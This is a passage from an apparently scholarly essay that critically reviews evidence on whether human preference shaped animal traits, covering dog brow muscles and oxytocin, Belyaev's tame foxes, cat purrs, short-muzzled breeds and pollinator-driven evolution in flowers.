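An experiment published in 2015 by Miho Nagasawa and colleagues gave Kaminski's team a further reason to expect selection on the muscles around the eye. Nagasawa's team measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and infants, in the urine of dogs and their owners before and after 30 minutes together. They did the same with hand-reared wolves and their owners. Oxytocin rose in the dogs that gazed longest at their owners, and in those owners, but not in the wolves or their owners. The team proposed that dogs and people had evolved a feedback loop, in which eye contact raises oxytocin in both and the oxytocin encourages more eye contact. Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, later found that a dose of oxytocin also made dogs of old Japanese breeds gaze more.

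The comparison with wolves has not held up well. Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues reanalysed the 2015 data in a 2016 commentary with the same title as the original article, *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*. Women made up 82 per cent of the dog owners but only 55 per cent of the wolf owners. Oxytocin rose in women whichever animal they owned, and stayed level or fell slightly in men. The owner's sex made a bigger difference than the animal's species, though the effect of sex fell just short of statistical significance.

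The original team had found a link between gaze and oxytocin in dogs but no significant link in wolves. That alone does not show that the species differ. When Kekecs and colleagues compared the two species directly, they found no significant difference. The experiment included 28 dogs but only 11 wolves. Even if the link were as strong in wolves as in dogs, a test of 11 wolves would miss it 71 per cent of the time.

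Upbringing is another difficulty, because the dogs were pets and the wolves lived in enclosures. Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021), in *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release*, compared 10 wolves and 11 dogs that staff at the Wolf Science Center in Austria had hand-raised and kept in packs. Each animal could come to the fence for five minutes of petting, then had a short training session. Their oxytocin was unrelated to how long they spent in physical contact with people, but in ten pet dogs it was higher when they had spent more time in contact with their owners. So the hormone response may come from living as a pet. The study did not exactly repeat the 2015 experiment, because it analysed touch instead of gaze. The effect is unreliable even in pets. In *Canine Endogenous Oxytocin Responses to Dog-Walking and Affiliative Human–Dog Interactions*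 (2019), a trial with 26 dogs, oxytocin did not change substantially after contact with people.

Even a sound result about gaze would not show that people had selected for the eyebrow muscle, because it would support only selection for eye contact in general.

### Brow raises with no face to look at

If dogs raise their brows to influence people, they should do it more when someone is paying attention. *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs* (Kaminski, Hynds and colleagues, 2017) found some support for this. Dogs moved their faces more when a person faced them than when she turned her back, and the brow raise was one of the two movements that increased most. Showing the dogs food had no such effect, which suggested that the movements were not just signs of excitement. But facial movement increased overall, and the team found no evidence that dogs adjusted particular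 expressions to the person's attention.

A later experiment gave the opposite result. In *'Puppy Dog Eyes' Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021) trained 21 pet dogs, 20 Labradors and one Labrador cross, to wait at a booth for food or a toy. In one condition, a machine delivered the reward. In the other, a smiling experimenter sat in the booth, faced the dog and handed over the reward. The dogs raised their inner brows more often when the booth was empty and they had no face in front of them, although the owner sat nearby and the experimenter worked the machine from behind a divider.

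The team then coded eye movements in 95 three-second clips. They recorded 211 events in which the eyes moved, the brows rose or both happened. The eyes moved in 198 of these (94 per cent), always while the brows were rising or already tense. In the other 13, the brows rose alone. Dogs therefore seem to raise their brows mostly as part of looking somewhere, and dogs at an empty booth probably looked around more than dogs with a face to watch.

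Every dog did the machine condition first, which could have affected the comparison, but the team found no trend in brow raises across clips within either condition. *Audience effect on domestic dogs' behavioural displays and facial expressions*, a 2022 study that also varied the social setting, found no significant effect on the brow raise.

These results make it less likely that dogs raise their brows on purpose, but they do not rule out selection by people, which requires no intent in the dog.

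They do, however, weaken the earlier comparisons. Dogs look at human faces more than wolves do, and the person in the 2019 films was standing, so a dog had to look up. Bremhorst and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the dogs raised their brows more often. The wolves also probably had larger enclosures and less reason to be interested in a visitor than lonely shelter dogs did. Bremhorst and colleagues call these explanations speculative. They less obviously explain why only dogs made the strongest raises, though a dog looking steeply upwards might need to raise its brows further.

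The shelter study has the same problem. A dog that keeps looking up at visitors will also raise its brows often, and adopters may have responded to the attention rather than the brows. If so, the brow raise would be a by-product of a habit that people like.

### The muscle in wild relatives

In 2024, H. F. Smith and colleagues reported that an African wild dog had both eye muscles, both well developed. Wild relatives should lack the eyebrow muscle if people created it by choosing among dogs. The team had dissected only one animal, but Smith told Scientific American that such a large muscle was unlikely to occur in only one individual. The team suggested that African wild dogs, which hunt in groups, use the muscles to communicate with one another.

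Coyotes are closer relatives of the dog. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, dissected ten coyotes from Texas and found a distinct LAOM in every one, similar in size and position to that of a dog they dissected for comparison. The title slightly overstates the evidence, because the team inferred the expression from anatomy and did not film live coyotes.

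Coyotes can interbreed with dogs, so the muscle might have come from a dog ancestor. The team obtained genetic results for four of the ten and found no significant dog ancestry. All four had between 21 and 68 per cent red wolf ancestry, so some may have inherited the muscle from red wolves. That would do little to support the domestication hypothesis, because red wolves are wild too. Sexton, Diogo and colleagues (2024), in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids*, also found the muscle in a coyote from Oregon, far from where the Texas animals lived, and in one from Pennsylvania. They could not clearly distinguish it in a third coyote, whose head was damaged.

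*Beyond Domestication* (de Souza‐Junior, Souza and colleagues, May 2026) provides the widest evidence. It reports dissections of 12 animals killed on Brazilian roads: four pampas foxes, two hoary foxes, four crab-eating foxes and two maned wolves. All 12 had both muscles. The South American lineage split from that of wolves and dogs about 9 to 10 million years ago, long before humans existed.

Some wild relatives of the dog lack a clear LAOM. Sexton and colleagues could not find it in two red foxes, and in two grey foxes it was either very weak or not separate from the muscle around the eye. An Arctic fox had something similar, but the specimen had deteriorated. de Souza‐Junior and colleagues cite this work as having documented the muscle in foxes, which is a stronger claim than the one in Sexton's own summary. They also warn that the preservation method and the dissector's experience affect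 whether anyone can separate such thin fibres from their neighbours, a caution that also applies to the wolves in the 2019 study.

The simplest explanation is that an early member of the dog family had the muscle and that grey wolves, and perhaps some foxes, later lost most of it. Otherwise the muscle would have had to evolve separately in South American species, African wild dogs, coyotes and dogs. Cunningham and colleagues mention reports of the muscle in tigers, horses and camels, so it may be older than the dog family and may simply help animals to see.

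Some of the 2019 team seem to have moved towards this view. Anne Burrows, who did dissections for the original studies, told Scientific American that she wondered whether the muscles had existed for a very long time, with wolves as the exception. Rui Diogo, another member of the team, co-wrote Sexton's article, which concludes that the muscles do not necessarily reflect selection by humans. *The Complexity of Communication in Mammals*, a review from January 2026, still gives the older account, describing the muscle as absent in wolves and as a product of domestication.

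### How the four claims stand

People probably like the expression, but the evidence is indirect. Neither Waller's nor Kaminski's team ran the obvious test of showing people the same dog with its brows raised and lowered. Larger eyes are part of the baby schema, but in the experiment by Borgi and colleagues, students rated adult dogs barely higher when their faces were more baby-like. Kaminski and colleagues cite an experiment in which children and adults preferred stuffed animals with visible whites to their eyes, so the appeal may have little to do with looking young.

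The claim that the expression helps dogs find homes rests on one correlation in 27 dogs. The study is worth repeating with more dogs and a separate measure of how often each dog looks at visitors. Even a firm result would not show that selection is happening now. Kaminski and colleagues acknowledge that rehoming matters for evolution only if the rehomed dogs are not sterilised and have more puppies. Neither team estimated how heritable brow raising is. Waller and colleagues used adoption as a stand-in for choices that people made thousands of years ago, when a dog that people fed could usually breed. Shelter records cannot test whether adoption is a good stand-in for those choices, though the idea is reasonable.

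Selection by people almost certainly did not create the muscle. People could have played a part only if wolves lost it before the ancestors of dogs split off, because dogs must then have regained it. If wolves lost it after the split, dogs simply inherited it. Cunningham and colleagues note that wolves went through a severe bottleneck, a sharp fall in numbers, after the split. Genetic drift could have removed the muscle from wolves at that point.

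It is still unclear whether selection kept or strengthened the trait. The ancestral wolves may have varied in this muscle, and people may have favoured the more expressive ones. The best behavioural evidence comes from *Differences in dogs' and wolves' human-directed greeting behaviour* (Capitain, Wirobski and colleagues, 2025), which avoided the mismatch between shelter dogs and park wolves. The researchers filmed 11 dogs and 11 wolves at the Wolf Science Center, all hand-raised in the same way, while familiar people greeted them through a fence for a minute. The dogs held their inner brows up for a larger share of the time, but they also gazed at the people more, so eye movements could again explain the difference.

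The people also smiled for longer at the dogs and made more frequent and more intense facial expressions. The person who coded these expressions did not know which animal the people were greeting. Capitain and colleagues could not tell whether the dogs' behaviour had prompted this warmth or a lifetime of warmer treatment had shaped the dogs. Of the 12 movements of the eyes, nose and mouth that they analysed, only the brow raise and, marginally, a lift of the upper lip differed between the species. Ear movements differed more, and the dogs' lowered and rotated ears suggested submission or uncertainty.

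There is also some evidence that dogs' facial muscles contract faster than wolves'. Burrows, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary divergence of facial muscle physiology between domestic dogs and wolves*, examined muscle fibres from six dogs and four wolves. Almost all of the dogs' fibres were fast-twitch, the kind that contracts quickly, compared with less than half of the wolves'. The samples came from two muscles around the mouth and cheek, so they are not direct evidence about the eyebrow. The team ran no statistical tests because they had so few animals. They suggest that barking may have contributed to the difference. The 2017 conference abstract had reported the reverse, a larger share of slow-twitch fibres in dogs than in wolves.

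Sexton and colleagues noticed one feature that might be unique to dogs. In both dogs they dissected, a Chihuahua and a pit bull mix, very thin strands of muscle ran around the brow ridge and below the eye, connecting the LAOM to the RAOL. They did not see these strands in coyotes or foxes. Two dogs are far too few to support a conclusion, but the strands would be worth looking for in wolves.

Domestication seems unlikely to have improved dogs' facial communication in general. Hobkirk and Twiss (2024), in *Domestication constrains the ability of dogs to convey emotions via facial expressions*, used combinations of facial movements to predict an animal's emotional state, and their predictions were more accurate for wolves than for dogs. People may still have favoured one appealing movement while breeding for head shapes that made other movements harder to read.

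If people did strengthen the brow raise, they may have done so by keeping the tamer animals, which looked at people more and moved their brows as they looked, rather than by choosing dogs for their faces. To check whether selection for tameness is enough, Kaminski and colleagues proposed examining the same muscles in silver foxes that breeders had selected for tameness alone.

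## Breeding experiments and breed records from domestic species

The silver foxes that Kaminski and colleagues wanted to examine belong to the best-known experiment on domestication, which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in Novosibirsk, Siberia, in 1959. He believed that the first animals to live with people had mainly needed to be tame, and that floppy ears, white patches and other typical domestic features had come along with tameness. If he was right, much of what people find appealing in a dog's looks is a by-product of tameness and could have spread without anyone preferring it.

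### Breeding foxes for tameness

Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who led the work after his death, described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where the pup could go to other pups instead. Staff repeated the tests every month until the pup was six or seven months old.

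They then sorted the foxes into classes, with Class III for those that fled or bit when handled, Class II for those that tolerated handling, and Class I for those that wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. By the 1990s, the team allowed no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females to breed. Nobody trained the foxes, and most lived in cages with little human contact, so differences in tameness should have been largely inherited.

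In Darwin's terms this was methodical selection, since the breeders had a goal and kept scores. The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of how fast it should have worked. The team cross-bred foxes, swapped newborns between mothers and transplanted embryos, and estimated that about 35 per cent of the variation in how foxes reacted to an experimenter was genetic. For a normally distributed trait, breeding from the top 5 per cent of males and the top 20 per cent of females gives selection differentials of 2.06 and 1.40 standard deviations, or 1.73 on average. The response is then 0.35 × 1.73, or about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. After five generations, the average fox would be as tame as the tamest one or two in a thousand of the founders.

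The real figure was probably lower, partly because some genetic effects do not pass intact from parent to pup. Even so, the equation predicts rapid change. Elite foxes made up 18 per cent of pups by the tenth generation and 35 per cent by the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations, they made up 70 to 80 per cent of the selected population.

Ordinary farm fox pups begin to show fear at about six weeks, but the selected pups did so at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, stress hormones in the selected foxes' blood had fallen to slightly more than half the level in a control group, and by generations 28 to 30 the level had halved again.

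These changes are unsurprising because they are closely related to tameness, but the changes in appearance are harder to explain. White patches appeared between the eighth and tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, the team saw some foxes with shorter legs and tails, and some whose jaws did not meet properly.

Trut argued that these were by-products, because genes that govern the brain and hormones also affect the timing of development. Newborn foxes have floppy ears, for example, and delayed development might keep them floppy into adulthood. In foxes with a gene variant that Belyaev named Star, the cells that later produce pigment reach parts of the skin about two days late. Some may die as a result, leaving white patches in the fur.

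### The neural crest explanation

Domestic mammals are said to share a set of features called the "domestication syndrome", which includes tameness, white patches, floppy ears, shorter muzzles, smaller teeth and smaller brains. In *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals*, Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014) proposed that all these traits have a single source in the neural crest, a group of stem cells that forms along the back of an early embryo and then spreads through the body. These cells produce pigment cells, much of the skull, the precursors of teeth and the core of the adrenal glands, which help produce the body's response to fear.

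According to the neural crest hypothesis, breeders who keep the calmest animals tend to keep those with smaller or less active adrenal glands, and some of these animals have gene variants that reduce the supply of neural crest cells. A mild shortage of these cells would also affect the coat, jaws, teeth and ears. The parts of the body furthest from where the cells start should be the most likely to receive too few, and white patches do often appear on the paws and the tip of the tail. The brain does not develop from neural crest cells, but they influence its growth.

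Researchers can test the hypothesis in individual animals. If the same variants cause both tameness and white patches, the tamest foxes in the selected population should be the most likely to have white patches.

### Foxes that were already farmed

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) showed that the experiment's founding foxes descended from animals that fur farmers had bred since the 1880s on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. Wilkins and colleagues were therefore badly wrong to call them "effectively wild". In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry. A photograph from 1922 shows him holding one of his foxes in his arms. Geneticists examined the maternally inherited DNA of 24 foxes from the experiment and traced all of it to Canada.

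The Canadian farmers had deliberately bred foxes for white spotting and other unusual coats because they sold the fur. Some of their foxes also had floppy ears as adults. So these traits, like the face on the samurai crab, existed before the selection that was supposed to have produced them. Belyaev accurately described his founders as farm foxes, and Trut wrote that they were already tamer than wild ones. But Belyaev also called the unselected foxes "wild controls", which helped spread the story that he had domesticated a wild animal in ten generations.

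An ancestral trait can still become more common through selection, so Lord and colleagues set three conditions for calling a trait part of the syndrome. It must appear or increase sharply when selection for tameness begins, it must be significantly more common in the selected population, and the tamer individuals must be more likely to have it. The published frequencies bear on the second condition:

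| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Floppy ears, perhaps the experiment's most famous result, were only slightly more common in the selected foxes (23 in 10,000) than in the unselected ones (17 in 10,000). White patches and curled tails were much more common in the selected foxes, although the original reports did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Lord's team argue that drift could explain even large differences, because both populations descend from few animals and went through at least three bottlenecks. Trut's team brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding, which should have weakened drift, but drift is hard to rule out with only one selected population and one unselected one.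 If several separate lines selected for tameness all became whiter, that would be much better evidence that the selection caused the change.

Lord and her co-authors found no data on the third condition for any of the foxes' physical traits. The nearest evidence comes from rats that the same institute bred for tameness. Gene mapping showed that white spotting and tameness were inherited separately, which counts against a shared cause, at least in rats.

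Human preference may have favoured the puppy-like traits after all, through unconscious selection within a methodical experiment. Belyaev's team knew which traits they hoped to see and could see them while scoring the animals. Someone with a soft spot for pups with white faces might have rated them slightly tamer without noticing. Lord and colleagues say this kind of bias is difficult to control for.

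### Fox skulls and city raccoons

Trut had reported that the tame foxes' snouts were shorter and wider than those of other farmed foxes. Kistner, Zink and colleagues checked this in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021), using 73 adult skulls: 30 from the selected foxes, 23 from the unselected ones and 20 from wild foxes, nearly all trapped in eastern Canada. They recorded the positions of 29 points on each skull and measured its main dimensions and braincase volume.

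Once adjusted for size, none of the seven measurements differed significantly between the two farmed groups. The wild foxes had snouts about 2 per cent longer and braincases about 7 per cent larger than those of either farmed group. The selected and unselected farmed foxes differed slightly in overall shape, but each group differed from the wild foxes roughly two and a half times as much as it did from the other.

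The fox's face became a little shorter in captivity, but most of the change came before Belyaev's experiment. Kistner's team could not determine the cause. The Canadian farms started from a handful of breeding pairs, so chance may have played a large part. Farmers may also have unintentionally selected for tameness, since frightened foxes bred badly in cages and often ate their young. If so, Belyaev's idea could still be right, but the unselected foxes would be a poor substitute for wild ones.

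Shorter faces may not require breeding by people. In *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons*, Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used photographs uploaded by the public and found that urban raccoons had shorter snouts than rural ones. They consider this consistent with an early stage of domestication. Urban foxes also have shorter, wider snouts than rural foxes, but Kistner and colleagues point out that city food could be responsible. A softer diet might change how a jaw grows, or favour a different jaw over generations, and neither process depends on tameness or on people finding the animals cute.

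### The dispute over the syndrome

The criticism of the fox experiment led to a wider argument about whether the syndrome exists. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues accepted some points about the foxes' origins but objected that the three conditions were too strict and excluded features that nearly all domestic animals share. They wanted to define the syndrome by what the animals look like, whatever the cause.

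Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, replied that even the evidence for the shared features rests on poor comparisons. Researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from early domestic horses, and modern sheep with a wild species whose line had split off more than a million years earlier. Giant dog breeds have small brains for their size, but average-sized dogs do not differ significantly from modern wolves in relative brain size.

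The two sides are partly answering different questions. Domestic mammals could resemble one another in several ways without tameness being the reason. Gleeson and Wilson (2023) argue roughly this in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, attributing the shared changes mainly to domestication disrupting how wild animals compete, mate and reproduce. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (2025) notes that many scholars use the term "domestication syndrome" loosely, much as ecologists use "island syndrome" for changes that recur in island animals. *Why Anthropologists Should Study Dogs* (October 2026) still gives the older account, in which foxes bred for reduced aggression then developed other traits of the syndrome.

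In explaining the appeal of domestic animals, the link to tameness matters more than the definition. Selection for tameness clearly changed how the foxes behaved towards people. Some whimpered for company and licked their keepers' hands, behaviours that people respond to. But selection for tameness has not been shown to produce a puppy-like face.

### The cry in a hungry cat's purr

Cats may have a vocal counterpart to the baby schema. *The cry embedded within the purr* (McComb, Taylor and colleagues, 2009) reported that cats use a special purr when they want food. The team recorded the same cats purring while seeking food and in other situations, then played the recordings to people at equal volume. Isegoria's *Hungry cats mimic a baby's cry* (2009), citing a news report, gives the sample as 10 cats and 50 listeners. The listeners consistently rated the food-seeking purrs as more urgent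 and less pleasant, and cat owners were especially good at telling the two kinds apart.

The food-seeking purrs contained an extra peak in pitch between 220 and 520 hertz, far above the usual rumble. Babies' cries fall in a similar range, about 300 to 600 hertz. McComb's team suggested that the sound exploits an existing human tendency to provide care. The listeners liked these purrs less, so a sound does not have to be likeable to have this effect.

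The resemblance in pitch to a baby's cry is fairly weak evidence that the sound reminds people of a baby. Many sounds fall in that range, and an urgent sound might attract attention even if it doesn't resemble a cry.

It is also unclear whether human preference selected the sound over generations or each cat learns it. McComb told HealthDay (2009) that cats learn to exaggerate a cry already in the purr because it gets their owners to respond. She told Scientific American for *Manipulative meow* that owners probably tolerate the purr better than loud meowing, which may get a cat thrown out of the bedroom.

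Why Evolution Is True's *A cat's "solicitation purr" contains a cry* (2015) called it surprising that the team had not considered the alternative that the cry-like element evolved in cats as a way of manipulating owners. It suggested that other domestic animals would probably lack the element. Comparing cats with those animals would help but not settle the question, because only some mammals purr and a cat-specific sound could be older than domestication. Recordings of purring wildcats would be more informative. So would a comparison of related kittens whose owners responded to different sounds, which could show how much of the variation is inherited.

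Learning and selection can both work without intent. If a hungry cat varies its purr and the more cry-like version brings breakfast sooner, it may use that version more often without knowing what its owner thinks. But this changes only one cat's habits, which its kittens need not inherit. Selection would require the better purrers to leave more kittens. A weed that farmers overlooked in a rice paddy went on to set seed, but an earlier breakfast is much less directly connected to reproduction.

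*The Contextual Cat*, an article on cats in Anglo-Saxon England, cites a study by Nicastro in which domestic cats' meows differed from wildcats' in length and pitch and sounded far more pleasant. The article infers that cats with pleasing meows survived better. It also reports that cats try out different meows and learn which ones work on their owner, and this learning could produce much of the same difference.

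*Meows encode less individual information than purrs* (Russo, Schild and Knörnschild, 2025) compared meows from domestic cats and five wild species, including the African wildcat, the domestic cat's closest wild relative. The domestic cats' meows varied the most. The researchers think domestication expanded this variety, probably because it helped cats communicate with people. But the comparison used only four domestic cats, and only six meows from three African wildcats. The wild recordings came from a museum archive, while the researchers recorded the domestic cats as they waited for food or attention.

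In a comparison of eight cats, a statistical program matched 86 per cent of purrs to the right cat but only 64 per cent of meows. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because cats direct most of their meows at people. Meows would be harder to match if each cat adjusted them to the situation, which fits learning at least as well as selection for a fixed sound.

### The short muzzle

Pugs, French bulldogs and other short-muzzled dogs are a clearer case of people changing a face by breeding. Evidence from the foxes suggests that tameness did not shorten the muzzle, and so does evidence from dogs in general. Very short muzzles are specific to particular breeds. Lord and colleagues note that across a wide range of breeds, dogs' skulls do not differ consistently from those of other members of the wolf's genus.

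*That brachycephalic look* (Paul, Packer and colleagues, 2023) tested part of the common assumption that short-headed (brachycephalic) dogs are popular because they look like babies. The team collected 20 internet photographs of adult dogs from each of 42 breeds, and a researcher who did not know the hypothesis measured the faces. They then compared the results with existing measurements of each breed's muzzle, accounting for the breed's height because small dogs might have had larger eyes anyway.

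Breeds with shorter muzzles had taller foreheads and larger eyes relative to their faces. They did not have significantly smaller noses or rounder eyes. The result for eye size was significant when the team measured the muzzle with a tape that follows the curve of the forehead, which makes a dome-headed Chihuahua count as shorter in the muzzle, but not when they used a measure based on the length and width of the skull.

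So short-muzzled dogs have some but not all features of the baby schema. The study did not measure how cute people found the dogs or whether they would buy one.

Paul and colleagues offer two explanations for why the features occur together. People may have selected each of them, perhaps unconsciously, because they wanted a dog to nurture. Or breeders may have selected only the short muzzle, with the large eyes and forehead following as by-products. Bulldogs are thought to have begun as fighting dogs, and a short muzzle may have helped them fight, so their baby face may have started as a side effect of breeding for fighting.

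Breeders could lengthen the muzzle to improve the dogs' health and keep much of the appeal, but only if separate genes control the eyes, forehead and muzzle. Geneticists have found several variants associated with short heads, but nobody knows how much each contributes to the baby-like features.

A muzzle that is too short can obstruct a dog's breathing, and large, exposed eyes are prone to corneal disease. Yet ownership of breeds with these features has risen sharply in many countries. Paul's team cite research in which many owners understood the risks and chose the breed anyway. Some owners seem to deny that their own dog is ill, and others value the breed's temperament. A few researchers have suggested that a disabled dog can be more appealing because it needs more care.

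This devotion can help the harmful trait persist. A wolf that struggled to breathe would probably leave fewer pups, but a pug with the same problem may have an owner who keeps it cool, pays the vet and breeds from it, so poor health limits its breeding less than it otherwise would. Demand for the face also gives breeders a reason to produce more puppies.

Some of this selection is deliberate. Kennel clubs' written standards treat a short muzzle as a defining feature of most breeds with these genetic variants, so breeders have selected for it directly, though presumably few intended the breathing problems.

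### Fashion, film dogs and drift

A breed's rising popularity is weak evidence that people prefer its features, because buyers also copy one another. Copying alone can make some breeds common and others rare.

In 2004 Harold Herzog, Alexander Bentley and Matthew Hahn applied a model of drift to American breed registrations. In this model, each new owner copies the breed of another owner picked at random, and occasionally someone introduces a new breed. No breed is better than any other, but a few become very popular through luck. Herzog and his colleagues argued that random copying could explain much of how breeds' popularity varied and changed.

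A good fit does not rule out preference, because other processes can also produce a few favourites and many rare breeds. Random copying also changes a breed's share less when there are more buyers. Suppose a breed has 10 per cent of the market and 1,000 people buy a puppy each year, each copying a random owner. The breed's share will typically move by about 1 percentage point in a year. With 100,000 buyers, it will move by only about 0.1 points. A sudden boom in a large country therefore needs something that leads many buyers to choose the same breed.

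Stefano Ghirlanda, Alberto Acerbi and Herzog reported in 2014 that dog breeds often became more popular after appearing in a film, and that films with larger opening audiences tended to have larger effects. A film may introduce people to a breed they would have liked anyway, but it can also lead them to associate a hero's character with the breed that plays the part. In the second case, the breed's features may have little to do with its popularity.

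These changes also do not alter the breeds themselves. If a film doubles the number of collies, long noses become more common among dogs as a whole, but the collie's nose stays the same. To change a breed, people must favour some of its members over others.

There is some evidence that the popularity of short-muzzled dogs reflects more than random drift or a passing fad. Several breeds with similar faces have gained owners in many countries. Independent drift would be unlikely to produce this pattern, though buyers in different countries may be following the same fashion. Paul and colleagues warn that what looks like a permanent trend may be short-lived, and note that many long-muzzled breeds remain popular and that taste varies between countries. Changes in the muzzle itself are stronger evidence. In several of these breeds it seems to have become shorter over the past 50 to 100 years, which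 is a long time for a fad, and changes in which breeds people choose would not by themselves shorten the muzzle within a breed.

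## Field experiments with flowers, chicks and cuckoos

Breed records show which animals became common, but they rarely show how much of that was due to people liking them rather than to fashion, written standards or luck. With flowers and wild birds, researchers can alter one trait, or change which animal does the choosing, and measure support directly by counting visits, seeds, feeds or survivors. Intent is also easier to rule out than in dogs, because flowers and newly hatched chicks don't plan their colours.

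### One flower colour and two kinds of visitor

Most plants that need pollen from another plant depend on something to carry it. A bee or hummingbird that comes for nectar picks up pollen and leaves some of it at the next flower. The plant gets seeds and a chance to father seeds on other plants. The animal gets sugar, and bees also eat the pollen. Both sides benefit whether or not either acts for the other's sake.

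In 2003 H. D. Bradshaw and Douglas Schemske tested how much flower colour alone matters to pollination, using two closely related monkeyflowers from western North America. *Mimulus lewisii* has pink flowers that bumblebees pollinate, and *M. cardinalis* has red flowers that hummingbirds pollinate. The species also differ in many other ways, including petal shape and amount of nectar, so comparing wild plants would not isolate the effect of colour.

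A region of the genome called YUP controls whether yellow pigment forms in the petals. Bradshaw and Schemske crossed the pink species with the red one, then crossed the hybrids back to one parent species for four generations, each time keeping plants with the other species' version of YUP. By then the plants should have shared about 97 per cent of their genome with that parent. The swap turned the pink species' flowers yellow-orange and the red species' flowers dark pink.

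They set out about 50 plants of each colour at a site in California near where both species grow, and tested one species in 1999 and the other in 2000. The table gives visits per 1,000 flower-hours, where a flower-hour is one flower open for one hour of observation.

| | Bumblebees | Hummingbirds |
|---|---|---|
| *M. lewisii*, normal pink | 15.4 | 0.02 |
| *M. lewisii*, altered to yellow-orange | 2.6 | 1.4 |
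| *M. cardinalis*, normal red | 0.15 | 189 |
| *M. cardinalis*, altered to dark pink | 10.9 | 168 |

Hummingbirds visited the yellow-orange flowers 68 times as often as the pink ones, and bees visited the dark pink flowers 74 times as often as the red ones. These multiples are imprecise because hummingbirds made only one visit to a pink flower and bees made only two to red ones. The direction of both effects is clear, since the altered flowers received about 200 hummingbird visits if yellow-orange and about 180 bee visits if dark pink.

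Attracting a new visitor would not have been enough for the yellow-orange colour to spread, because those flowers lost so many bees that they received only 26 per cent as many visits as the pink flowers. Bradshaw and Schemske calculated that bumblebees would have to become nine times scarcer for the two colours to receive equal numbers of visits. The dark pink flowers received 95 per cent as many visits as the red flowers, and a doubling of the bees would have closed the gap.

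The YUP region may contain more than one gene, and the altered plants differed slightly from the normal ones in other floral traits, though hardly at all in nectar. The experiment shows that flower colour affects support. It measured visits instead of seeds and did not follow the plants' descendants, so it could not show that a preference changes a lineage.

### Nine generations with bees or hoverflies

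Gervasi and Schiestl (2017), in *Real-time divergent evolution in plants driven by pollinators*, followed the descendants of plants that came from the same stock but were pollinated in different ways. They raised 108 families of a fast-growing strain of *Brassica rapa*, the species that includes the turnip. Each family supplied one plant to be pollinated by bumblebees, one by hoverflies and one by hand. They divided each of these three groups into three lines of 36 plants and bred the nine lines for nine generations without crossing them with each other.

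In each generation, the researchers released five insects, one after another, into a cage with the 36 plants of a line. Each insect could visit up to three plants. Only 12 to 15 plants in a line received a visit, and the more seeds a visited plant produced, the more offspring it had in the next generation. In the hand-pollinated lines, the researchers picked 12 plants at random. All the plants had the same soil, light and water.

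After the ninth generation, the researchers crossed the lines within each group to keep inbreeding from distorting the comparison, then measured the offspring. The scent figures below are in picograms per flower per hour per litre of air sampled.

| | Bumblebees | Hoverflies | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height (cm) | 33.2 | 25.2 | 30.6 |
| Total scent | 4,111 | 2,286 | 2,410 |
| Phenylacetaldehyde (a scent compound) | 233 | 40 | 47 |
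| Petal area reflecting ultraviolet (%) | 49.8 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Days to flowering | 17.7 | 18.7 | 17.7 |

The plants in the bumblebee lines had become taller and much more fragrant. Given a choice between a plant from these lines and one from the hoverfly lines, the 43 bumblebees tested clearly preferred the plants that earlier bumblebees had selected. The 34 hoverflies tested showed no preference.

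Genetic drift was a serious alternative explanation, because with about 13 parents in a line, chance could shift the frequency of a common gene variant by some 10 percentage points in a generation. But the three lines in each group mostly changed in the same way, which would be unlikely under drift alone. Belyaev's fox experiment lacked this check.

The bees' preferences did not explain every result. Petal length and the number of open flowers did not increase, although plants with longer petals or more open flowers received more visits. Several scents became stronger although the bees had shown no detectable preference for them, probably because the plant makes them by the same chemical pathways as other scents, which would make the increases by-products. Someone who saw only the final plants might have concluded that the bees had preferred every trait that changed.

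The hoverfly lines changed differently. Hoverflies visited as often as bumblebees but transferred pollen less efficiently, and at first these plants produced far fewer seeds. By the end, their capacity to set seed without insects had risen 15-fold, and they had become shorter and lost some of their scent. When support is unreliable, selection can favour traits that reduce the need for it over traits that attract more of it.

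The plants pollinated by bumblebees became more attractive over the generations but did not produce more seeds per fruit. The number of visits was also capped, so a more fragrant plant could gain visits only by taking them from its neighbours. A preference can therefore change a lineage considerably without its members being any better supported than their ancestors.

The amount of nectar stayed the same, so the bees did not get better-stocked flowers either. Plants with no nectar, absent from the first generation, became most common in the bumblebee lines. Gervasi and Schiestl suggest that bees tolerate such plants because the bees also collect pollen. The experiment's design may also have helped these plants, since a bee that visits three plants at most has little chance to learn which ones are empty. Gervasi and Schiestl call many of the favoured traits honest signals because plants with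 more of them tended to have more nectar, but the link was very weak. The strongest correlation for any scent that changed was 0.15, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in nectar.

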